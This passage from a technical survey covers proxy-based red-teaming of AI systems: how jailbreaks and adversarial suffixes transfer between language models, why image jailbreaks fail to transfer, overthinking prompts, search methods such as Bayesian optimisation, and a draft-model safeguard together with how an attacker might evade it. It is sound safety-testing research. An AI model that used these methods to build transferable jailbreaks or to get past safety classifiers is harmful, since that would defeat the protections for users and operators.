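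A listener at the talk objected that a model before safety training and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but only the trained one would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that such a counterexample was possible. He argued that harmless prompts are a weak test of this kind of similarity, so a correlation that shows up even with them is stronger evidence. All 20 models in the study had already had safety training, so it included no such pair.

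### Making a proxy more like its target

Similar models often come from the same company and share training data, and the shared data could be the real cause of transfer. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and, in each pair, trained one model to imitate the target model's answers to harmless prompts. They never used the target's answers to harmful requests.

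Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest gain was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model also succeeded more often on the target than before. This was true both for the fixed set of prompts and for suffixes that the researchers optimised on the imitating model. The improvement was small for the smallest pair and larger for the bigger models. Imitation between two models of the same family hardly changed their similarity, probably because they were already very similar.

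The conference version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presents this as evidence that goes beyond correlation. It is stronger evidence than the comparison of existing models, but imitation changes the proxy's style and habits as well as its representations, and those changes could affect transfer on their own. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve. A useful control would be to train the proxy on a third model's answers and check that transfer to the original target doesn't improve.

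In his talk, Angell described how training a proxy to imitate its target can also weaken spurious worst cases, which make the proxy fail but not the target. One well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on a Qwen model, the proxy, but was weak on a Llama model, the target. After the Qwen model had learned to imitate the Llama model, the jailbreak became much weaker on the Qwen model too. Angell presented this as a single striking example, and it's unclear how many other jailbreaks behave the same way.

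### Which suffixes transfer

Some jailbreaks transfer between a given pair of models and others do not, a difference that the models' similarity alone cannot explain. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this difference with four open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and then tried suffixes on other requests and other models.

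Their explanation relies on the "refusal direction" identified in earlier work. Researchers find this direction by averaging a model's representations of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding the direction to the representation of a harmless prompt can make the model refuse that prompt, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful prompts.

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and the first measured position along the refusal direction. A request might sit at (5, 1) on its own and at (2, 5) with a suffix. The suffix has then pushed it 3 units away from refusal and 4 units sideways. Ball and colleagues found that three quantities correlate with transfer:

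- how far along the refusal direction the request is without a suffix (requests that start further along are harder to jailbreak);
- how far the suffix pushes the request back;
- how far the suffix moves it sideways, which matters less and varies between models.

A suffix optimised for one request was only slightly more likely to work on requests with a similar meaning than on other requests. Across 990,000 combinations of suffix and request for each model, similarity of meaning explained at most about 5% of the variation in success. Some requests were easy to jailbreak with many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others, so a tester who discards every suffix that fails on its original request would lose them.

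Suffixes from a Llama model with stronger safety training worked better on a Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. A proxy that is easier to jailbreak than the target may therefore produce many suffixes that fail on the target. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in size and training data.

### Images that did not transfer

Many chatbots are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Researchers expected image jailbreaks to transfer between these models because altered images transfer between classifiers and adversarial text transfers between language models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images to make a model answer many harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus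 score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

The images always worked on the model they were optimised for but had almost no effect on the others, even when the two models shared a language model or an image-processing part. The researchers then optimised images against eight models at once, which had improved transfer in earlier work on other systems. These images took no more steps to find than an image for a single model and worked on all eight, but they failed on every model outside the group.

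To find out how similar two models must be, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to models with a shared starting point. They attacked one model and tried the image on close relatives:

| Model that received the image | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | – | about 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through its training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
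| Same starting point, training split into two stages | – | no transfer |

Even further training on the same data removed most of the effect. Attacking eight closely related models at once worked much better, though few testers of a closed model will have eight near-copies of it. The joint attack brought the score on a ninth model close to the maximum, except when the target was the model with two-stage training.

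Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they failed to find transferable images but did not prove that none exist. They mention a later paper that claimed some transfer to other open models, but note important differences between the two studies. Their result is also limited to one kind of attack, in which a program uses the model's parameters to adjust the image.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on representations

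Gupta and colleagues, working with two researchers from that study, later argued that attacks on the input can transfer because models that learn from similar data respond to inputs in similar ways. Attacks on a model's internal representations usually do not transfer, because each model arranges its representations differently.

For example, two networks might calculate the same two numbers, *a* and *b*, from any input, and both output *a*. The first stores them in the order (*a*, *b*), and the second in the order (*b*, *a*). If a change to the input raises *a* by 3, both outputs rise by 3. But if an attacker directly adds 3 to whichever number is stored first, the first network's output rises by 3, while the second's stays the same because the attack changed *b*.

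The paper's proof covers any reversible linear rearrangement of the representation. The first network's output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, so the two networks always give the same output. Adding δ to both representations changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second network's output as to raise it. With H numbers in a representation, the attack's effect on the second network is typically about 1/√H of its effect on the first. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where H is 4,096, that would be about 1.6%.

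The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments:

- **Image classifiers.** They trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting points. Changes to the pixels of an image transferred between them. Changes to the representations mostly did not, apart from some in the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least.
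- **Language models.** Instead of text, they fed in optimised lists of numbers that correspond to no actual words. These rarely worked on independently developed models. The optimisation was also unstable and gave very different results from one run to the next, which weakens this evidence.
- **Vision-language models.** They optimised text suffixes on two models and tried them on 14 others from the collection that Schaeffer's group had used. Some suffixes worked on every request, but a single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one model and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model.

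If the explanation is right, attacks on representations should transfer between models that arrange their representations similarly. To test this, Gupta and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 closely related models including the original. Attacks on representations now transferred consistently. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for these related models and below 0.05 for independent models. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

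This is a stricter similarity than the one Angell's group used. They counted shared neighbours, and rotating a network's representations doesn't change which ones are close together. The two networks in the example above would score 1, the maximum, yet the internal attack fails to transfer between them. A tester with a text jailbreak can therefore look for a proxy that shares many neighbours with the target, but an attack on representations probably needs a close relative of the target.

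### Whether images count as input

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later statement of the argument, says that an image jailbreak counts as an attack on representations, even though an image is also an input, because models share the same text but translate images in their own ways. Most of the models in these studies use an adapter to convert the output of an image-processing network into numbers that the language model can use. The language model therefore receives an image as internal numbers that depend on the adapter.

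Gupta and colleagues found that, just after the adapter, different models represented the same image very differently. When they bypassed the adapter and optimised the numbers it would have passed to the language model, the attacks did transfer. This supports the idea that the adapters are responsible for the failure to transfer.

The proof alone doesn't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, however. If two vision-language models gave the same output for every image, an altered image would affect both equally, even if their adapters differed. The models must therefore respond differently to the jailbreak images. Different adapters are a plausible reason, but the theory didn't predict that image jailbreaks would behave like attacks on representations, since changes to pixels transfer well between classifiers.

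Image jailbreaks that transfer reliably between models whose representations differ greatly after the adapter would be the clearest evidence against the explanation. Number-based attacks that transfer between independent language models with a cosine similarity near zero would also count against it. A text jailbreak that fails to transfer would not refute it, because the claim is only that attacks on the input can transfer.

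Models that process images without a separate adapter offer a harder test. Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that image jailbreaks did not transfer between such models, and Gupta's group suggests that their image representations must differ as well. If researchers measure similarity only after a transfer attempt fails, they can attribute almost any failure to different representations. In a fair test, they would measure similarity first, predict which pairs of models the jailbreaks will transfer between, and then try the images.

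### Output length as a stress measure

The length of an answer is much easier to measure than its harmfulness, which jailbreak studies rely on a judge to rate. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some inputs make them write far more than usual. The operator pays for the extra computation, and enough long answers at once could slow the service for other users. The stress measure f(x) is the number of tokens (word pieces) the model writes.

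*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to search for mathematics problems that produce long outputs, by altering ordinary problems so that the facts no longer fitted the question. In one experiment, the algorithm ran only on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers then gave the resulting problems, unchanged, to four other models. The original problems came from two collections of simple word problems, SVAMP and GSM8K, and one of competition problems, MATH. The table gives the average output in tokens for the original and altered problems.

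| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (proxy) | 811 → 2,002 (2.5×) | 1,755 → 2,959 (1.7×) | 4,806 → 8,968 (1.9×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685 → 2,475 (3.6×) | 918 → 2,845 (3.1×) | 1,259 → 11,697 (9.3×) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 427 → 3,465 (8.1×) | 1,195 → 5,296 (4.4×) | 6,513 → 11,722 (1.8×) |
| GPT-o3 | 117 → 825 (7.1×) | 337 → 1,317 (3.9×) | 1,303 → 3,406 (2.6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 321 → 737 (2.3×) | 869 → 1,879 (2.2×) | 3,334 → 5,635 (1.7×) |

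The paper reports 7.1× for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, but its token counts give 9.3×. Its headline figure of 26× comes from a different experiment, in which the algorithm searched the target model directly, and it compares the longest outputs instead of the averages.

Every target wrote more, and in nine of the 12 cases its output grew by a larger factor than the proxy's. The selection effect normally makes an input look worse on the proxy than on the target, but several targets here were more sensitive to the altered problems than the proxy was. An operator estimating costs needs the number of added tokens, not just the growth factor. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking added more tokens than the proxy on all three collections, while GPT-o3 and Gemini added fewer on all three. GPT-o3's 7.1× growth on SVAMP is only about 700 extra tokens, because it normally answers these problems in 117.

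In Wang and colleagues' averages, transferred problems produced longer outputs than problems found by searching the target directly in five of the 12 cases, although the researchers say that transferred problems produce shorter ones. The comparison is rough because the models' outputs on the original problems also differ between the two experiments. For example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 202 tokens on SVAMP in one and 685 in the other. Each search also started from only ten problems. When the researchers repeated a direct search on SVAMP ten times, the average output length had a standard deviation of about 1,700 tokens, so comparing single runs can easily rank the two methods wrongly.

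A better test of the proxy's value is to compare its problems with confusing problems made without a search. One such set consisted of problems from which people had removed a necessary fact by hand. The transferred problems produced longer outputs than these in 10 of the 12 cases, though again the figures come from separate experiments. On SVAMP, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,475 tokens on the transferred problems and 2,319 on the handmade ones, so almost any badly formed SVAMP problem may be enough to make it write at length. On MATH, the averages were 11,697 and 4,323, so the search probably did help there.

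The averages also don't show whether the proxy ranked the problems correctly. The problem that produced the longest output on Qwen3-14B might have produced one of the shortest on GPT-o3. To find out, a tester would need the output length for each problem on both models, ideally over several attempts.

The search scored outputs on both their length and their number of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often appear when a model goes back over its own reasoning. When transferred to DeepSeek-R1, problems found with 70% of the weight on length produced average outputs 45% to 87% longer than problems found by searching for length alone. With equal weights, the outputs were longer on GSM8K but much shorter on SVAMP and MATH. A proxy search may therefore work better when its score differs from the measure the tester cares about, but the results vary too much between runs to establish which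 weighting is best.

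## Using proxy search in red-teaming

A red-teamer can use a proxy in six steps:

1. Fix the stress measure, the failure threshold and the allowed inputs before the search starts. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to count any odd result as a failure.
2. Run a sample of inputs on both the proxy and the real system, including plenty that the proxy scores highly. The search will end up among those, and good agreement on average is weak evidence about them.
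3. Search the proxy for many different candidates, since any one of them may be spurious.
4. Run the candidates on the real system, together with some random inputs for comparison.
5. Refit the proxy to the new results and search again, because the first round usually reveals inputs that it overrates.
6. Report the confirmation rate and the number of runs behind it.

### Choosing what to search for

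For a chatbot, the stress measure is usually a harmfulness score from a second AI model. A search that maximises only this score often produces strange text that no ordinary user would type and that a simple filter can block. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, therefore also rewarded likely text, an idea they took from adaptive stress testing. They trained one language model to continue a harmless conversation in a way that leads another to write something unsafe. Leaving out two scaling factors, the score was

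harm of the reply + harm of the whole exchange + γ × average log-probability of the attacking text.

The log-probability comes from the target model and is higher for text that the target is more likely to write. A larger γ gives more natural text but fewer unsafe replies. With γ at 0.25, 39% of the replies from Llama-3.1 8B were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best of the other methods. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is under the target model, was a little under twice as high for the attacking text as for the target's own writing, and almost four times as high for text from a rival program, AdvPrompter. The worst case under this score depends on γ, so a tester has to report γ with the result.

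### Checking agreement on the most stressful inputs

Few papers show how well a low-compute proxy picks out failures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) give figures for BlenderBot, an early chatbot, in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Their proxy was a classifier that rates how offensive the user's message is, without running the chatbot. The real stress measure was the same classifier's rating of the message and the chatbot's reply together. They could run 20,000 messages on the chatbot, and chose them either at random or by taking those the proxy rated most offensive.

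| Source of messages | Correlation with real score | Share of messages run | Failures, random | Failures, proxy's top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model Bloom | 0.24 | 2% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Written by the language model OPT | 0.46 | 4% | 4.2% | 41.5% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 0.41 | 17% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.35 | 32% | 2.8% | 6.5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.24, the failure rate rose almost tenfold when the testers could be very selective about which messages to run. With Empathetic Dialogues, they had to run about a third of the messages, and the rate only a little more than doubled. Some of the agreement arises because an offensive message raises the rating of the exchange whatever the chatbot replies.

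The same kind of proxy did worse than random selection on GPT-3 when the task was to continue a piece of text. GPT-3 produced toxic text for 34.1% of 10,000 random prompts, but for only 24.0% of the 10,000 prompts that the proxy rated most toxic. A tester who first ran a few hundred prompts of each kind would probably have noticed the problem before running the rest.

When a set of inputs is small enough to run in full on both models, one number can summarise how much the proxy's choice costs. *Fidelity Regret* (2026), which compares simulators of genetic circuits, defines it as

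regret = max f − f(p),

where p is the input with the highest proxy score. In the three-input example from the first section, the proxy chose A, with a real stress of 2, while the worst input, C, had 8. The regret was 6.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose that a proxy run costs a hundredth of a real run and the tester can afford 1,000 real runs. Real stress and proxy scores both follow a standard normal distribution, and the candidates are independent. If the tester skips the proxy and runs 1,000 random candidates, the highest stress averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, according to the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The alternative is to screen many candidates on the proxy and run only its top scorers on the real system:

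| Budget spent on proxy | Candidates screened | Real runs | Highest stress, correlation 0.7 | Highest stress, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

At a correlation of 0.7, splitting the budget evenly between the proxy and real runs finds an input almost as stressful as the worst of all 50,000 candidates. Using 90% of the budget on the proxy works equally well at that correlation, but is worse than using no proxy if the correlation is 0.2. A tester who is unsure of the correlation should therefore keep at least half of the budget for real runs. An even split beats using no proxy whenever the correlation is above about 0.08.

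The difference is larger for a tester who wants many failures. Suppose any stress above 3 counts as a failure. The 1,000 random runs produce 1.35 failures on average. With an even split, the 500 real runs produce about 33 at a correlation of 0.7 and 3 at a correlation of 0.2. The confirmation rate at 0.7 is only about 6.5%, but that is roughly 48 times the 0.135% failure rate of random inputs.

These gains depend on the proxy using very little compute. In the SimFusion tests, the simplified driving simulators were at most four times as fast as the detailed ones. At that ratio, half of the budget covers only 2,000 candidates, and the highest stress is about 3.4 at a correlation of 0.7 and 3.2 at 0.2.

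Real searches also break the example's assumptions. An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next input, so it can beat the table's figures with or without a proxy. But its candidates tend to resemble each other and share the proxy's errors, and testing 500 variations on one spurious input reveals little more than testing one. The normal model also assumes that the correlation holds among extreme inputs. If the proxy's top 1% were no more stressful than average, the 500 real runs would reach only about 3.0, however high the overall correlation.

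A tester may be content with any input from the worst 1% instead of the single worst. *BOOST* (2025), which concerns the design of small power grids, uses a formula for the chance that a shortlist contains at least one such input. For N candidates, g of them truly among the worst, and a shortlist of s, the chance is

1 − C(N − g, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 1,000 candidates, ten of them in the worst 1%, a shortlist of 100 contains at least one with a chance of about 65%. The formula treats the shortlist as a random draw, so this is what a worthless proxy would achieve. With a correlation of 0.7 under the normal model, success is almost certain, while a proxy that backfires could do worse than 65%. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) studies the chance of success for correlated proxies. *Ordinal Optimisation and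 the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) turns the question round and asks how many candidates to screen for a chosen chance of success.

### Learning the failure score from real runs

Bayesian optimisation builds its proxy from runs of the real system. The tester runs some random inputs and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of every untested input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program uses these estimates to choose the next input, runs it on the real system, refits the model and repeats.

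A common way to choose which input to run next is by expected improvement, the average amount by which an input would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 0.5. An input that is certain to score 0.6 has an expected improvement of 0.1. An input that is equally likely to score 0 or 1 has an expected improvement of 0.25, so the program runs the second input, even though its average score is only 0.5.

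Lee and colleagues applied this to chatbots by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their program also penalised messages that resembled the failures it had already found. On the Bloom messages, 10.3% of its runs were failures, compared with 0.8% for random messages. Adding the low-compute classifier's rating to the model's inputs raised this to 12.4%. A version that could also replace words in the messages reached 41.2%.

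The GPT-3 results are better evidence for step 5. The classifier alone had done worse than random choice, but Bayesian optimisation reached 59.1% with the classifier's rating and 50.6% without it. The fitted model apparently learned from real runs how to use a rating that was misleading on its own.

The proxy model can also start from tests of other AI systems. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) first trains a Gaussian process on those earlier results, since many models fail on the same or similar questions. It then considers only inputs that the target is likely to fail and runs the one whose score is hardest to predict, which keeps it from testing near-copies of a known failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 30% of the mathematics problems that *ProEval* selected from existing questions, compared with 7% of those selected at random. For yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning,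 the rates were 48% and 17%.

The program can also show promising questions to a language model and ask for harder ones. On mathematics, 28% of the new questions made Gemini fail, compared with 7% when the language model had no guidance. On yes-or-no questions, the gain was smaller, from 30% to 40%. A version that required varied topics had a failure rate of 26% on yes-or-no questions, lower than with no guidance, though its failures were more diverse.

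Results from unsuitable models can make an estimate less accurate. When Huang and colleagues estimated a model's overall error rate from tests of dissimilar models, the estimate was up to 100 times further from the truth than when they used well-chosen ones. Their program selects models that have behaved like the model being tested on other tests, and makes no estimate if it finds fewer than three.

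A tester who has both a fitted model and a fast simulator must also decide which to trust at each step. *Robust Active Learning for More Efficient and Reliable Paths to Optimal Design* (2026) proposes a rule for this. For each new candidate, it runs either the fast simulator alone or both the fast simulator and a slower one. It can later run the slower simulator on a candidate that still looks competitive.

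### Searching the real system directly

If the real system takes little time and compute to run, a tester may be better off searching it directly, without a proxy. Every failure found this way is genuine, and the tester doesn't have to build a proxy or check how closely it matches the system. Direct search is especially attractive for systems that contain a large language model, because nobody can translate such a model into constraints a solver could handle.

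*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, a direct search tool for controllers that use language models. LENS starts from a valid input, such as a table of traffic demand between each pair of sites, and makes a series of edits. After an edit, it runs both the controller and an ordinary optimiser, and measures how far the controller falls short of the optimiser. It uses reinforcement learning to learn which edits tend to widen that gap.

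With hundreds of values to adjust, improving one can undo the gains from another. LENS therefore searches in stages, freezing important values while it adjusts the others. To measure a value's importance, it tries other settings for that value while holding the rest fixed, and subtracts the average gap they give from the current gap. If the current gap is 10 and other settings for one demand give an average gap of 3, that demand has an importance of 7, and LENS freezes it. With this method, LENS found gaps 1.5 to 11 times as large as plain reinforcement learning did.

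One of the controllers, LMTE, uses a language model to divide traffic between routes, and scored above 99.5% for accuracy on test data. LENS found demands for which LMTE carried less traffic than the optimum, by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. When neither the individual demands nor their total could exceed the largest values in the training data, the gap was still about 15%, which was 2.8 times the largest gap found by simpler direct searches. A second controller, which assigns jobs to graphics processors, fell short by at most 4 units of throughput on its test set, but by more than 100 on inputs that LENS found close to the controller's training data.

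Even LENS can save runs with a crude stand-in. Because each edit is small, it can measure the gap at every second step and reuse the last measurement in between. Compared with measuring at every step, this made the search 1.5 times as fast and the gap 8% smaller. Measuring at every fourth step made the search 2.8 times as fast and the gap 13% smaller.

LENS also found the same gap as the solver-based MetaOpt on demand pinning, the hand-written routing heuristic, although it took longer. Only MetaOpt proves that this gap is the largest possible. LENS returns the largest gap from its five runs, with no indication of whether a longer search would find a larger one. There is no such proof for LMTE, so its real worst case may be larger than 57.5%.

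### Cheap tests that rank models

A developer may want to know which of several models is easiest to attack before looking for particular prompts. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests that use little compute can predict the results of red-teaming that uses much more. Their red-teaming combined six attack methods, which produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any of its prompts worked. They ran this on 33 open models, for a total of more than seven million attempts.

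They compared it with three cheap tests:

- **Direct prompting** sends the harmful request unchanged.
- **Prefilling** supplies the first words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues.
- **Embedding attacks** adjust the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without looking for real words.

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one processor. Direct prompting and prefilling took about 1 second, and embedding attacks took about 5 seconds.

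Direct prompting ranked models from different families in almost the same order as the full set of attacks did. Its rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests, even though most models answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests. The share of plain requests a model answers is a poor guide to how often the full set would succeed. Embedding attacks predict that better, and the paper reports a linear correlation of 0.87 for its best low-compute test.

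Direct prompting needs at least 50 requests to rank models well. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests, there is about a 60% chance that it will answer none in a sample of 50, so it may tie at zero with a much safer model. Ranking safer models will therefore take more requests. The tests covered only small models, mostly below 10 billion parameters, and attacks that existed by early 2025.

Unlike the correlation in the budget example, a high correlation here is across models rather than prompts. It can help a developer choose between versions of a model during safety training, but it doesn't produce jailbreaks. Direct prompting could also make a version trained specifically to refuse plain requests look safer than it is.

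### Small draft models as a warning

Transfer between language models can also help a defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes each user's prompt to a very small model before the main one sees it. The small model writes 20 draft answers, and a safety classifier checks them. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts (at least four of the 20), the system refuses the prompt.

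A jailbreak doesn't have to work on the draft model every time. The main tests used two small draft models, with 125 million and 135 million parameters. Ordinary prompts almost never led them to write anything unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts are a strong signal.

With the smaller one, the system missed 32% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier did when it read only the prompt, and 17% fewer than when it read the main model's finished answer. Compared with reading only the prompt, the reduction was 57% for one attack method and 8% for another. Detection took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the main model's full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

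The system allowed 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as the classifier alone. Those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, so the figure may be lower for harmless questions about drugs or weapons. An attacker who knows which draft model is in use could search for prompts that affect only the main model. Cai and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the two models divide text into different pieces.

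### What a report may claim

The strength of a claim depends on what the tester ran and on how complete the search was:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One input fails on the real system | The worst case is at least this bad |
| 33 of 500 candidates fail on the real system | A confirmation rate of 6.6% for this proxy and this search |
| A heuristic search finds no failure | This search, with this budget, found none |
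| A solver proves that an ordinary proxy has no failure | The proxy has none, but the real system may |
| A solver proves that an over-approximation has no failure | The real system has none among the allowed inputs |

For the last claim, the solver can stop as soon as its upper bound falls below the failure threshold. If it runs out of time before then, not finding a failure proves nothing about safety. Even a complete proof may not hold on the real system because of rounding errors.

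The confirmation rate doesn't measure the risk in everyday use, and it means little without the failure rate of random inputs from the same set. A report should give both rates. It should also count near-copies of one failure separately from distinct failures. For a system with random outputs, such as a chatbot, it should state how many times the system was run on each input and how many of those runs failed.

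A person should check a sample of the verdicts too. In the ProEval tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the questions and the reference answers. The researchers solved 80 of the questions by hand and found that eight of the reference answers were wrong. On five of those eight, the model under test had given the same wrong answer, so the automatic check had recorded a failure as a pass.
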